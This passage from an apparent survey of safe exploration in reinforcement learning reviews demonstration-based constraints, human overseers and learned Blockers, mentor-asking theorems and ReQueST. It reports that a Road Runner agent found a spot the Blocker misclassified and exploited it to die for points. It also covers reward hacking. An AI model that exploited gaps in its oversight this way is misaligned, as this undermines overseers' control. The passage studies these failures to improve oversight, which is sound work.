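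They summarise each driver's behaviour by its average totals of certain features, such as speed or closeness to other cars. They assume that each constraint limits some weighted sum of these features. If two drivers both stay under the limit, any mixture of their behaviour does too, because the average of two numbers below a limit is also below it. The safe set therefore consists of all mixtures of the demonstrations. An agent can pursue a new goal inside this set. In the paper's driving example, it learns from drivers who turn left or right and then has to drive straight on.

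Lindner and colleagues also prove that this is the largest set anyone can certify from the demonstrations alone. For any behaviour outside it, they can construct goals and constraints under which every demonstrator behaved perfectly but the new behaviour is unsafe. The same demonstrations could also have come from a world where that behaviour is safe. The method identifies acceptable behaviour but never dangerous behaviour, and its safe set grows only as people demonstrate more varied behaviour.

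Lindner and colleagues show that it can be unsafe to instead learn a reward function that explains the drivers' behaviour and have the agent maximise it. For example, a rule might allow a driver to use a fast lane on at most 30 percent of trips. The best lawful policy uses it on exactly 30 percent, chosen at random. A reward function makes this mixture optimal only if the two lanes are equally good under it. Using the fast lane on every trip is then also optimal, even though it breaks the rule.

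The guarantee is harder to use for catastrophes than for ordinary driving rules. Designers have to estimate the features from a limited number of recorded trips, which leaves a possible error of ε in each constraint. The number of trips the theorem requires grows with 1/ε², so reducing the error from one in a hundred to one in a million would multiply that number by 100 million. The theory also does not cover hazards outside the chosen features. For example, if the features leave out the floor surface, they cannot distinguish the ledge from the corridor.

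Researchers have made less progress on transferring constraints to new tasks. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) gives conditions under which a constraint learned from several tasks guarantees safety on another. However, its analysis does not account for errors caused by having few demonstrations, and its experiments do not include real-world problems.

Like the robot's own log, demonstrations rarely show how to recover from trouble. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018) point out in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* that demonstrations usually stay close to the normal path, so a policy trained on them does badly elsewhere. In their experiment, a person landed a simulated drone on a small platform several times. The drone then tried to land while the person watched, took over when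 it went wrong, and gave control back. Training on both the demonstrations and the interventions gave better landings than training on the same amount of demonstration data alone, and matched its performance with 32 percent less data on average. The interventions helped because they began in the states that the drone's mistakes had led to.

### An overseer who blocks dangerous actions

An *overseer* is a person who watches the agent and blocks dangerous actions. This works well while somebody is watching, but reinforcement learning can take millions of steps, too many for a person to watch. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to automate the job by training a *Blocker*, a classifier that imitates the overseer's decisions to block.

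In their scheme, the overseer sees the current state and the agent's proposed action. If the action is catastrophic, the overseer substitutes a safe one and the agent receives a penalty. The system stores every proposed action, with a label showing whether the overseer blocked it. After 4.5 hours, the researchers train the Blocker on these labels, and it permanently replaces the overseer. They set its alarm threshold low because a false alarm does far less harm than a missed catastrophe.

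They tested the scheme on three Atari games in which a neural network learned from screen images. Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so they designated one outcome in each game as catastrophic. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level.

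Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the overseer and then the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked with other agents, including one trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

In Road Runner, the death rate fell fifty-fold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but 16 million frames at the lower rate would still include about 1,600 deaths. Road Runner can die in many different ways, whereas the forbidden zone in Pong looks the same every time.

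An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker did much worse. Dying at the right moment makes the game repeat part of the first level, where the agent can earn more points than on the second, and agents often learn to exploit this. The Blocker prevented the usual version of this trick, and deaths stayed rare for most of the training. But after about 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. This position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the Blocker presumably misclassified it as safe. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

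The agent tried many actions and repeated those that earned more points. If the Blocker failed to stop a death that earned points, the agent was likely to learn to repeat it, even without knowing that the Blocker existed. In much the same way, a planner finds errors that make a world model's predictions too favourable. Saunders and colleagues reviewed the 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and retrained the Blocker. This reduced the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001. A few wrong labels had evidently caused many of the deaths, but corrections made after a failure come too late if the failure is a real catastrophe.

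### Why the Blocker has to stay

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received large penalties for catastrophes but whose actions nobody blocked. These agents learned to avoid most catastrophes, but the catastrophe rate never seemed to reach zero. One likely reason is that the agents chose their actions partly at random, so they might occasionally pick a bad one. Another is that they might have forgotten what they had learned, as in the cycle that Lipton and colleagues described.

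To separate the two, the researchers took an agent that had mastered Pong under the Blocker and counted how often it still attempted a catastrophe. They switched off the randomness, the learning, or both. The table gives the attempts per game.

| How the agent chooses actions | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always its preferred action | 0.079 | 0 |

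Removing only the randomness increased the attempts, while stopping the learning reduced them with or without randomness. Forgetting was therefore the main cause. In another trained agent, the probability of the catastrophic action kept varying between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3 long after the agent had mastered the game. An agent that keeps learning can start attempting catastrophic actions again at any time, so a period of good behaviour does not justify removing the Blocker.

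### The cost of the labels

Saunders and colleagues estimated the overseer's working time with a simple formula:

total time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation and saw one attempted catastrophe in every 166 observations. Training the Blocker required 120 attempted catastrophes, so the overseer had to work for about 16,000 seconds, or a little over 4 hours.

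The middle number was low only because the new agent kept heading for the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, attempts fell to about one in 100,000 observations. If the researchers had started with an agent this careful, collecting 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days of continuous watching. A safer agent makes it harder to train a Blocker because it provides fewer examples to learn from. The Blocker is still needed, since the agent can forget what it learned or meet a situation in which its caution fails.

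Human oversight also takes a long time when hazards are hard to reach. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player can die by walking off a ledge, and there are ledges in many rooms. At the time of Saunders and colleagues' study, agents might have needed 100 million frames to find all those rooms. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a person would need at least a year to watch that many frames.

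Testing a Blocker needs examples too. A Blocker that misses 2.5 percent of attempts would still have about a 5 percent chance of stopping all of 120 new ones, so passing that test is weak evidence against any miss rate below 2.5 percent. To rule out a miss rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence, the designers would need about 3,000 attempts. They couldn't simply reuse old attempts, because the agent's behaviour changes as it learns, as it did in Road Runner.

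Saunders and colleagues suggested several ways to reduce the labour. An agent could deliberately look for catastrophes early on, while the overseer is there to block them. Overseers could explain why an action is dangerous, so the agent learns more from each label. They could also take breaks while the agent stays in familiar territory, provided it always calls them back when it reaches somewhere new.

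Lastly, they suggested that an agent might learn a good world model by exploring safely, then use it to predict which actions would be catastrophic without trying them. They compared this to how chemists avoid some chemicals that nobody has ever been exposed to. But chemists can do this because they know that related substances have hurt people or animals, and have reason to think that similar molecules behave alike. A robot that has only driven the corridor has no such record of harm to generalise from.

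### Catastrophes that nobody can prevent at the last moment

In all three Atari experiments, the overseer could prevent the catastrophe just before it happened. Saunders and colleagues call such catastrophes *locally avoidable*. Many other catastrophes must be prevented earlier. For example, a driver who brakes one metre from a wall has braked too late, even though nothing had gone wrong a few seconds before. To prevent such a crash, the overseer or the Blocker must detect the danger while there is still time to act, and a world model can help by predicting where the current course leads.

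*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to combine a world model with a Blocker, mainly to save human time. The agent learned a model of a small grid world and used it to plan. A person blocked dangerous moves for up to 1,000 steps, and then a Blocker took over. The agent's successful plans later served as training examples for an ordinary policy. On a grid of 16 squares with a fire to avoid, this agent had 7 catastrophes during training, compared with 54 for an agent with a Blocker but no model. On a larger grid with water to avoid, the counts were 22 and 157.

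The world model helped mainly by speeding up learning. Without a Blocker, the model-based agent had 49 catastrophes on the small grid, compared with 162 for the agent without a model. The Blocker added the person's knowledge, but imperfectly. After training on 1,000 steps, it recognised every dangerous move in a held-out test on the water grid, but the agent it guarded still ended up in the water 22 times, probably because the agent later tried moves that the test did not include.

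Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, used the world model to extend the Blocker's foresight. Their method, MBHI, trains four world models and four Blockers from different starting points. Before each real action, it works as follows:

1. Each world model imagines what will happen over the next few steps if the agent follows its current policy.
2. The Blockers score every imagined step for danger. MBHI averages their scores at each step and takes the highest average along the trajectory.
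3. If this score is above a threshold, a planner takes over. It uses the world models to search for a sequence of actions that earns reward and keeps away from danger, and the agent carries out the first of them.

Xu and colleagues compared two versions of a simulated puck that must reach a target without touching an obstacle. One can stop within a single step, while the other needs about a dozen because its top speed is 0.025 units per step and it can change its speed by only 0.002 per step. A Blocker that checked only the next action worked for the first puck but failed for the second, because by the time the next action would cause a collision, it was too late to brake. MBHI predicted ten steps ahead for the slow-braking puck and had almost no collisions with either. It also had fewer catastrophes than the other methods on a simulated robot arm and on two tasks with a simulated four-legged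 robot.

The person labels only the obstacle itself as unsafe, and the world model learns how the puck moves. It can learn this in open space because the puck brakes the same way everywhere. Together, the label and the model determine when the puck must start braking, without any example of braking too late. This works as long as movement near the hazard follows the same rules as movement elsewhere.

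On the ledge, that condition might not hold. Suppose the caretaker labels only the fall as unsafe. The world model would have to predict whether the wheels will slip, which it cannot learn from the robot's safe data. If she labels the whole ledge as unsafe, the model only has to predict that the robot is about to drive onto it, which it can learn well enough from driving in the corridor. So what the overseer labels as unsafe determines how much the model must learn about the hazard.

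MBHI also changes how the agent explores. Hansen and Wang's curiosity reward sent the agent wherever its world model was least certain. Xu and colleagues multiply a similar reward by (1 − B)^α, where B is the Blocker's danger score and α is a positive number the designers choose. If B is 0.9 and α is 2, only 1 percent of the reward remains. The agent therefore seeks out places that are unfamiliar but apparently safe. This protects it only from dangers the Blocker can recognise, so the agent would still seek out an unfamiliar hazard with a low score.

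Averaging the danger scores in step 2 is another weakness. If one of the four world models predicts a collision with certainty and the other three predict none, the average score could be about 0.25. The thresholds in the experiments were 0.96 or 0.99, so the agent would continue. Although the scores are not true probabilities, a rule that requires near-unanimous predictions of danger is poorly suited to a rare catastrophe that only one model predicts. Using the highest score instead would be more cautious but would cause more false alarms.

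Overseeing these tasks took about three hours for the puck and the robot arm, and about five for the walking robot. To keep the time short, Xu and colleagues often started the agent near an obstacle, and they hid the penalty for collisions so that it would not learn to keep away too soon. Both methods yield more examples, which are scarce when the agent is careful. They are harmless in a simulator, but with a real robot they would mean creating near-accidents on purpose and relying on the overseer to stop every one. MBHI also needs data for its world models, so it begins with 100,000 random steps before its safety checks start.

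Designers also need to know how far ahead to look, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge takes some understanding of the task. In their puck experiments, looking further than necessary took more computing time but made little difference to the number of catastrophes. When the lookahead was too short, the slow-braking puck could not stop in time. For a new hazard, designers may not know how early a catastrophe becomes unavoidable.

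### Learning from interventions on real robots

By 2020, researchers had used interventions to train real vehicles, but on simple tasks such as driving along a straight road or around a rectangular track. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a four-wheeled delivery robot on the harder task of driving along a corridor past boxes and walking people, using only its camera images. A person held a joystick and took over whenever the robot did something wrong. Training needed no reward function. Each time the person took over, the robot learned a value of +1 for the person's action and −1 for the action it had been about to take. It then passed these values back to earlier situations, so it also learned to avoid what led up to an intervention.

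Training took 15 minutes, including about 7 minutes of human supervision. Afterwards, the robot passed fixed obstacles in 85 percent of trials and walking people in 90 percent. It made an emergency stop in all 20 trials in which someone suddenly stepped in front of it. A robot trained only to copy demonstrations, with the same amount of human data, succeeded in 50, 45 and 60 percent of these trials, respectively.

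These results are impressive for so little training, but they fall far short of the reliability needed to prevent a catastrophe. A robot that failed to stop 14 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing all 20 trials. Peng and colleagues describe their method as safer and more efficient. It is safer during training, because a person is ready to take over. But no Blocker replaces the person when they leave, so safety depends entirely on what the robot has learned.

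The more recent *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce the person's role further. It trained a robot arm on five tasks, including plugging in a USB connector, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. A scheduling program learns when to let the arm follow its own policy and when to help. It can steer the arm back towards a recorded successful attempt, or run a scripted routine that reopens the gripper and tries again. The trained arm succeeded in about 90 percent of trials, and a person had controlled only 0.77 percent of the training steps. With HIL-SERL, an established method that relies on an operator's corrections, the person controlled 54 percent of the steps and the arm succeeded in about 84 percent of trials. Two other methods from 2026 that automate part of the operator's job needed human control for 14 and 19 percent of the steps.

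This line of work mainly aims at efficiency. Lin and colleagues measure success and human labour but do not report how many dangerous events occurred. Their scheduler sometimes withdraws its help to test how well the arm performs alone. That is sensible when the worst likely result is a dropped ring, but it would be a bad way to test whether a robot can handle the ledge. For real danger, they keep a human override outside the learning system, which the operator needed mostly early in training, when the inexperienced policy could enter unsafe states.

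The recorded interventions also differ from those in the Atari experiments, where the overseer blocked only actions they considered catastrophic. An operator training a robot arm takes over because the gripper has missed the ring, the arm is stuck, or it is about to hit something. A Blocker trained on these records could not tell the dangerous moments from the merely unproductive ones unless the operator labelled them separately. It would also have few examples. In the USB task, the operator controlled about 170 of some 18,000 training steps, and every improvement in efficiency reduces that number.

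## What can be proved about learning without a fatal mistake

The experiments with overseers counted catastrophes in particular tasks. A theorem can also cover untried tasks if its assumptions hold there. But most theorems about learning don't help with catastrophes, because they assume the agent can recover from every mistake.

### Why ordinary guarantees allow fatal mistakes

Theorists usually judge a learning agent by its *regret*, the total reward it loses while learning compared with the best policy. A good algorithm has *sublinear* regret, meaning that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. If the regret after T steps is √T, for instance, the agent loses an average of 0.1 per step over 100 steps, but only 0.001 over a million.

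*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses two small worlds to show why no algorithm can guarantee low regret when some mistakes are permanent. In the first world, action a gives a reward of 1 per step, while action b moves the agent to a state where it gets no reward forever. The second world swaps the two actions. On its first step, the agent has no evidence about which world it is in. If it picks an action by tossing a coin, it has an even chance of getting permanently stuck in either world. If it favours one action, it is more likely to get stuck in the world where that action is the bad one. In at least one of the worlds, its expected regret is therefore at least about half of the available reward, however long it runs.

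Many theorists avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, and others by assuming that the world resets after each episode. Some instead compare the agent with the best policy from its current position, so an agent already in a trap is judged only against the best it can still do there. Kosoy points out that algorithms with such performance guarantees for broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring.

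### What happens to an agent that tries everything

An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proved that an agent that looks only a limited distance ahead can meet this standard. The paper's example, Inq, explores more often when it expects to learn more.

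Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that an asymptotically optimal agent is in danger. For any event, such as the agent's destruction, with probability 1 either the event happens or a time comes after which the agent has no recognisable opportunity to cause it. They call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer destroy itself. An advanced agent in the real world normally has many ways to destroy itself, and it could lose them all only by losing much of its freedom to act. The theorem assumes that the environment never offers nearly maximal reward forever.

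The proof resembles the two-worlds argument. Suppose the delivery robot drives along the ledge 50 times and then never again, although it often has the chance. A second world is identical except that the 51st trip brings the maximum reward forever. The robot's experience would be the same there, so it would also stop after 50 trips and miss the reward. It would then fail the standard, which covers every computable environment, including the second world. An agent that meets the standard must therefore keep returning to the ledge. If each trip carries a 1 percent risk of a fall, its chance of surviving k trips is 0.99ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows.

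The theorem shows that the standard is a bad goal where the world contains fatal mistakes. It doesn't mean that robots now in use will destroy themselves, because it concerns an unlimited future and a standard that practical systems don't meet. An agent can reasonably decide that some questions aren't worth the risk of answering. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a simplified AIXI with two actions. One always gives half the maximum reward. The other gives nothing until some unknown step, which may never come, and the maximum from then on. The agent tries the second action early, but if that action still gives nothing at step 100, the probability that it will ever give any reward is 1 in 103, and the agent permanently stops trying it.

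The agent Mentee explores by deferring to a *mentor*, a person or policy that it can ask what to do. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the limit, it earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and its probability of handing over control falls to zero.

### The chance of surviving every round

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved guarantees for a finite number of rounds. In each round t, the agent sees an input xₜ, which describes its situation, and either chooses an action yₜ or asks the mentor. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The agent's probability of surviving all T rounds is the product

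μ₁(x₁, y₁) × μ₂(x₂, y₂) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T)

Even a low average risk per trip can leave a robot with a poor chance of surviving many trips. If it survives each trip with probability 0.999, its chance of surviving 1,000 trips is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. To have a 99.9 percent chance of surviving them all, it would need to reduce the risk to about one in a million per trip.

Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret as the mentor's survival probability minus the agent's, and require the total to approach zero as T grows. This is possible even though risks only add up over time, because the designers choose T beforehand and can make the agent more cautious when it has to survive for longer.

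The agent never observes the payoffs, and its only feedback is what the mentor does when asked. In reality, people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. A safe trip along the ledge looks the same whether the risk was zero or one in a thousand.

To use an answer more than once, the agent must be able to apply it to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption *local generalization*. Write m(x) for the mentor's action in situation x. Then for any two situations x and x′,

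|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

The left side is the difference in safety between the mentor's action for x and the mentor's action for x′ when the agent is in situation x. On the right, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the situations, and L limits how fast the difference can grow with distance. Suppose L is 0.01 per centimetre, and the caretaker has shown the robot what to do 50 centimetres from the edge. If the robot does the same at 48 centimetres, its risk is at most 0.02 higher than if it had asked the caretaker again.

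### Why a few questions may not be enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can be almost certain to fail, even with local generalization, if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In the worst case, the agent's regret then approaches 1 as the rounds increase, which means the mentor would certainly survive but the agent almost certainly wouldn't.

Their construction makes the safe action hard to guess. Suppose each input is a random number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 strips. In each strip, one of two actions is safe. The other has a risk that rises from zero at the strip's borders to 0.00005 in the middle, which local generalization permits if L is 1. A coin toss for each strip decides which action is safe there, so an answer about one strip gives no information about the others.

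If the agent has a million rounds and 1,000 questions, it can ask about at most 1,000 strips. It has to guess in at least 9,000 others, and about half of those guesses will be wrong. That makes about 450,000 wrong actions with an average risk of 0.000025, which together reduce its chance of survival to about e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000.

The agent is in most danger when it has many more strips than it can ask about and visits each one many times, so the number of strips has to lie between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With a million strips, local generalization would limit the risk of each wrong action to 0.0000005, and an agent that was wrong in every round would still have at least a 60 percent chance of survival.

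### An algorithm that asks in unfamiliar situations

A real mentor's behaviour usually follows a pattern rather than being set by a separate coin toss for each strip of floor. If the pattern is simple enough, the agent can learn it from fewer answers. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and they measure the complexity of this class in two ways.

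The *VC dimension* is the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains a policy to match each possible combination of yes and no answers. Suppose the caretaker uses a ledge only if it is wider than some width w. For a single ledge, w can be chosen to give either answer. For two ledges of different widths, no value of w approves the narrower one and rejects the wider, so the VC dimension is 1. The coin-toss policies have an infinite VC dimension, since adding strips always allows more combinations.

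The *Littlestone dimension* is stricter. It is roughly the number of mistakes an opponent can force on even the best learner by choosing the inputs. For the width rule, it is infinite, because the opponent can keep choosing widths within the range where the learner is still unsure, and each time reveal the answer the learner didn't predict.

The positive theorem requires either a finite Littlestone dimension or a finite VC dimension with *smooth* inputs. Inputs are smooth if an opponent can choose only a probability distribution for the next input and cannot concentrate it on a tiny range. This prevents the opponent from endlessly targeting the widths the agent is uncertain about.

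The algorithm begins with a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class, and gives each policy equal weight. For two possible actions, each round works roughly as follows:

1. With a small fixed probability, the agent asks the mentor regardless of the situation. It then reduces the weight of every policy that would have chosen a different action.
2. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random, favouring those with more weight, and notes which action that policy proposes.
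3. It searches its record of unfamiliar situations for those in which the mentor took the proposed action. If the closest is within a set distance of the current situation, the agent takes the action.
4. If none is close enough, it asks the mentor, who chooses the action, and adds the situation and the answer to its record.

The random questions limit how often the agent disagrees with the mentor, and the distance check limits the danger of each disagreement. If the agent disagrees 200 times and each disagreement adds at most 0.00001 to the risk, the total added risk is at most 0.002. Reducing the distance makes each disagreement safer but requires more questions. Plaut and colleagues prove that the distance can shrink as T grows at a rate that makes both the total regret and the proportion of rounds with a question approach zero.

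The algorithm doesn't need a world model or any examples of catastrophe. It learns about hazards only from the mentor's choices, and it never learns why the mentor avoids the ledge. Because the algorithm doesn't use payoffs, the guarantee holds for any pattern of danger that satisfies local generalization.

### When the agent's actions change its situation

In this model, the agent and the mentor face the same inputs, which can hide a serious mistake. Suppose the robot drives onto a ramp so steep that not even the caretaker could stop it sliding off. From then on, she has no better chance than the robot of avoiding a fall, so the robot's regret for what follows is zero, even though she would never have driven onto the ramp.

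Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether an agent could also earn high reward when its actions change its situation permanently. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can. The paper compares the agent and the mentor in separate runs from the same starting point. If the mentor enters a permanently good state and the agent a permanently bad one, the agent's regret now includes almost all the reward it could have earned.

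This result requires local generalization for transitions as well. If the robot reuses the caretaker's action from a nearby position, the probabilities of its next states must be close to those under the action she would choose in its current position. The algorithm again follows a default learner in familiar situations and asks the caretaker in unfamiliar ones.

The proof then uses the safety result to bound how much reward the agent loses relative to the mentor. Suppose the small differences in transition probabilities add up to at most r over the whole run. At any step, the agent's probability of being in a bad set of states is then at most r higher than the mentor's. With rewards between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most r × T over T steps by being in worse states. It loses at most another r through its choices within those states, for a total of (T + 1) × r. If r is 0.001 and the run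 lasts a million steps, the agent loses at most about 1,000 units, or 0.001 per step, and this average loss approaches zero as r does.

Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for environments with infinitely many states and irreversible changes. With finitely many states, an agent could eventually ask about every one, but a real robot never sees exactly the same situation twice, so it has to judge which earlier situations are similar enough.

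### Other ways to get a guarantee

Kosoy's agent also asks for help, but it uses a list of hypotheses instead of a measure of distance. Each hypothesis describes how the world works and how the advisor behaves. The agent first gives them all equal probability, then repeatedly picks one at random and follows the best policy for that hypothesis over a fixed number of steps. If any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take the agent's next action, the agent lets the advisor act instead. As evidence accumulates, the agent discards hypotheses that have become very improbable.

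This works because Kosoy assumes that the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value, so any action the advisor might take is safe. The advisor must also have at least some small probability of taking an optimal action in every state. The agent can then outperform an advisor who chooses safely but otherwise almost at random, whereas Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agents nearly match their mentor.

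Kosoy's agent needs few delegations. The bound on their number grows with the fourth root of the planning horizon, so a horizon 10,000 times longer makes the bound about 10 times larger. But the bound also grows with the number of hypotheses raised to the power of 1.5, and it holds only if the list of hypotheses is finite and includes the true one. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an environment with a slippery ledge if no hypothesis on the list describes the ledge.

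An agent can do without a mentor if it already knows a safe way to behave. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the designers supply a policy whose expected safety cost per episode is strictly below a limit. The agent follows this policy until it has enough data to consider others. It then overestimates the safety cost of actions it has rarely tried, rules out any policy whose estimated safety cost exceeds the limit, and picks the most promising of the rest. With high probability, every policy it uses stays within the limit. If the designers know that a safe policy exists but not what it is, the paper guarantees only that the total violation stays bounded.

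An agent can achieve "zero violation" here and still cause catastrophes, because the limit applies to expected cost. Suppose each fall costs 1 and the limit is 0.001 per episode. A policy with an expected cost of 0.001 is acceptable, but over 1,000 independent episodes it has a 63 percent chance of at least one fall. The limit cannot be zero, because the known policy's expected cost must be below it. The agent must also observe safety costs and start afresh after each episode, so the theorem suits harms that are tolerable in small amounts.

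In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) accept some damage during training and limit how often the agent takes unsafe actions. In their simplest algorithm, the agent tries several options and permanently drops any that causes damage. If an option causes damage with probability μ, it takes 1/μ trials on average to find out that it is unsafe. Finding two unsafe options with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01 would therefore take about 110 trials of those options in total. The agent eventually finds every unsafe option and never drops a safe one.

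Castellano and colleagues extend this to sequences of actions, where damage may appear several steps after the mistake that made it possible. The agent marks an action as unsafe if it causes damage directly or leads to a state where every action is unsafe. The bound on learning time grows with the longest delay before damage can appear. The method finds hazards reliably, but the agent must experience damage to find them, so if the ledge were the only hazard, the robot would learn to avoid it by falling off once.

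More recently, Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replaces the mentor with an option to abstain. The agent experiments only where its input is similar enough to past inputs to guarantee that a mistake won't be catastrophic. This gives sublinear regret when the inputs are independent draws from a single distribution. If every input is far from all the others, the agent has no safe way to discover where acting would help, so sublinear regret is impossible. The approach also requires abstaining to be safe, as it usually is for a delivery robot that can wait in the corridor, but not for a car at full speed.

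### How well the assumptions fit real hazards

Plaut and colleagues rely on a measure of similarity that rates situations as close only when they are similarly dangerous. In their example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based only on size would still treat them as nearly the same. They argue that a better description of the situation would place the two cases far apart. The agent doesn't need that description or the value of L, but it needs accurate distances. This amounts to perfect detection of unfamiliar situations, which they acknowledge is an open problem.

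Suppose pictures of the dry ledge and the icy ledge are 0.01 apart on the robot's scale, but the action that is safe on the dry ledge is 50 percentage points more likely to cause a fall on the icy one. L must then be at least 50, and the bound on added risk grows in proportion to L. If the distance threshold is 0.02, the robot treats the icy ledge as familiar and doesn't ask. The theorem is still true, but its bound may be too large to be useful. A robot that judged similarity mainly by colour, as the video models in an earlier experiment appeared to do, could even confuse the ledge with the corridor.

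The number of questions is another difficulty, because human time was already the main burden in the experiments with overseers. In the 2025 theorem, the bound on questions over T rounds grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is how many numbers describe a situation. Ignoring constants and other factors, a million rounds would need about 32,000 questions if n is 1, and about 530,000 if n is 10. A camera image contains far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and suggest that starting with recorded data could reduce them considerably. These are worst-case limits, so an agent might need fewer questions in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

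The guarantees of Plaut and colleagues also depend on how well the mentor avoids catastrophe. A mentor who survives each round with probability 0.9999 has a 37 percent chance of surviving 10,000 rounds. An agent that copied her perfectly would have zero regret but the same 37 percent chance of surviving. Cohen and colleagues note that the mentor doesn't have to be an expert at earning reward, but the designers must be able to trust her not to cause the disaster they fear.

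A mentor needs to know less about danger than an overseer, who has to recognise it in whatever the agent proposes. Cohen and colleagues point out that some dangerous sequences of actions may be so complex and unfamiliar that a person would fail to recognise them, but would also never carry them out. An agent that leaves exploration to this person avoids those sequences, while an overseer might fail to block them. If the person can recognise dangerous actions as they arise, Cohen and colleagues prefer having them block those actions, because this interferes less with the agent.

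Finally, help has to arrive in time. In the mentor models, the agent asks for help and gets an answer before anything else happens. A surgeon supervising a robot might manage this if the robot can pause, but a driver asked to take over during a skid probably can't. The agent can also ask only about its current situation. If a robot first asks for help when its wheels are slipping on a ledge, its caretaker may have no safe action left to suggest.

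## Asking people to judge imagined accidents

An agent that can ask a person only about its current situation may ask too late to avoid an accident. A world model lets it ask earlier, about situations it has never been in. The model generates an imagined trajectory in which something goes wrong, a person marks the dangerous moments, and a reward model learns from those marks. The agent can then avoid such moments without ever having experienced one. The person can take as long as they like to answer, unlike an overseer who has to block actions as they happen.

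### How ReQueST chooses its questions

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, turned this idea into a method called ReQueST. They assume that nobody has told the agent how its environment works, what earns reward or which states are unsafe, but that a person can recognise good and unsafe behaviour on seeing it. The method has three stages:

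1. The agent acts in the real environment without human feedback, and the recordings train a generative model of trajectories. One part of this model generates plausible starting states, and the other is a world model.
2. The algorithm uses the generative model to compose imagined trajectories, called queries. A person labels every step of a query as good, unsafe or neutral, and an ensemble of four neural networks learns to predict the labels. The algorithm then composes new queries, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied with the predictions.
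3. The agent goes to work in the real environment, planning with the world model and the reward model.

The reward model turns labels into rewards by averaging the four networks' probabilities for each label, multiplying each average by a fixed number of points, and adding the results. In one task, a good step was worth 1 point, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. If a step's average probabilities are 80 percent for good and 20 percent for unsafe, its predicted reward is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so the agent would choose to do nothing instead.

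Random trajectories would waste much of the person's time, so ReQueST searches for four kinds of query:

- Uncertain queries are those on which the four networks disagree most. If two networks rate a step 90 percent likely to be unsafe and two rate it 10 percent, the person's answer will correct at least two of them.
- High-reward queries show what the reward model currently rates as the best behaviour. Some of it will be *reward hacking*, behaviour that scores well only because the reward model is wrong, and the person can correct the error before the agent acts on it.
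- Low-reward queries show what the reward model rates as the worst behaviour. They add examples of danger, which are rare in ordinary experience.
- Novel queries are as different as possible from those the person has already labelled. They help early on, when the networks know too little for their ratings to be a useful guide.

Reddy and colleagues tested each kind of query by leaving it out. In Car Racing, a video game in which driving off the road counts as unsafe, performance dropped most without the low-reward queries. In a simple navigation task, only the uncertain queries made a difference.

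### Informative questions and realistic ones

A query that scores well on one of these objectives may show something that could never happen. ReQueST therefore chooses the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ · log p(τ)

J(τ) measures how well the trajectory meets the chosen objective, and p(τ) is the probability the generative model assigns to it. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so unlikely trajectories receive a penalty scaled by the weight λ.

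Suppose the delivery robot can ask about an ordinary trip down the corridor, with J = 1 and log p = −2, or about a fall from the ledge, with J = 6 and log p = −16 (a probability of about one in ten million). If λ is 0.1, the corridor trip scores 0.8 and the fall scores 4.4, so the robot asks about the fall. If λ is 1, the scores are −1 and −10, so it asks about the corridor trip.

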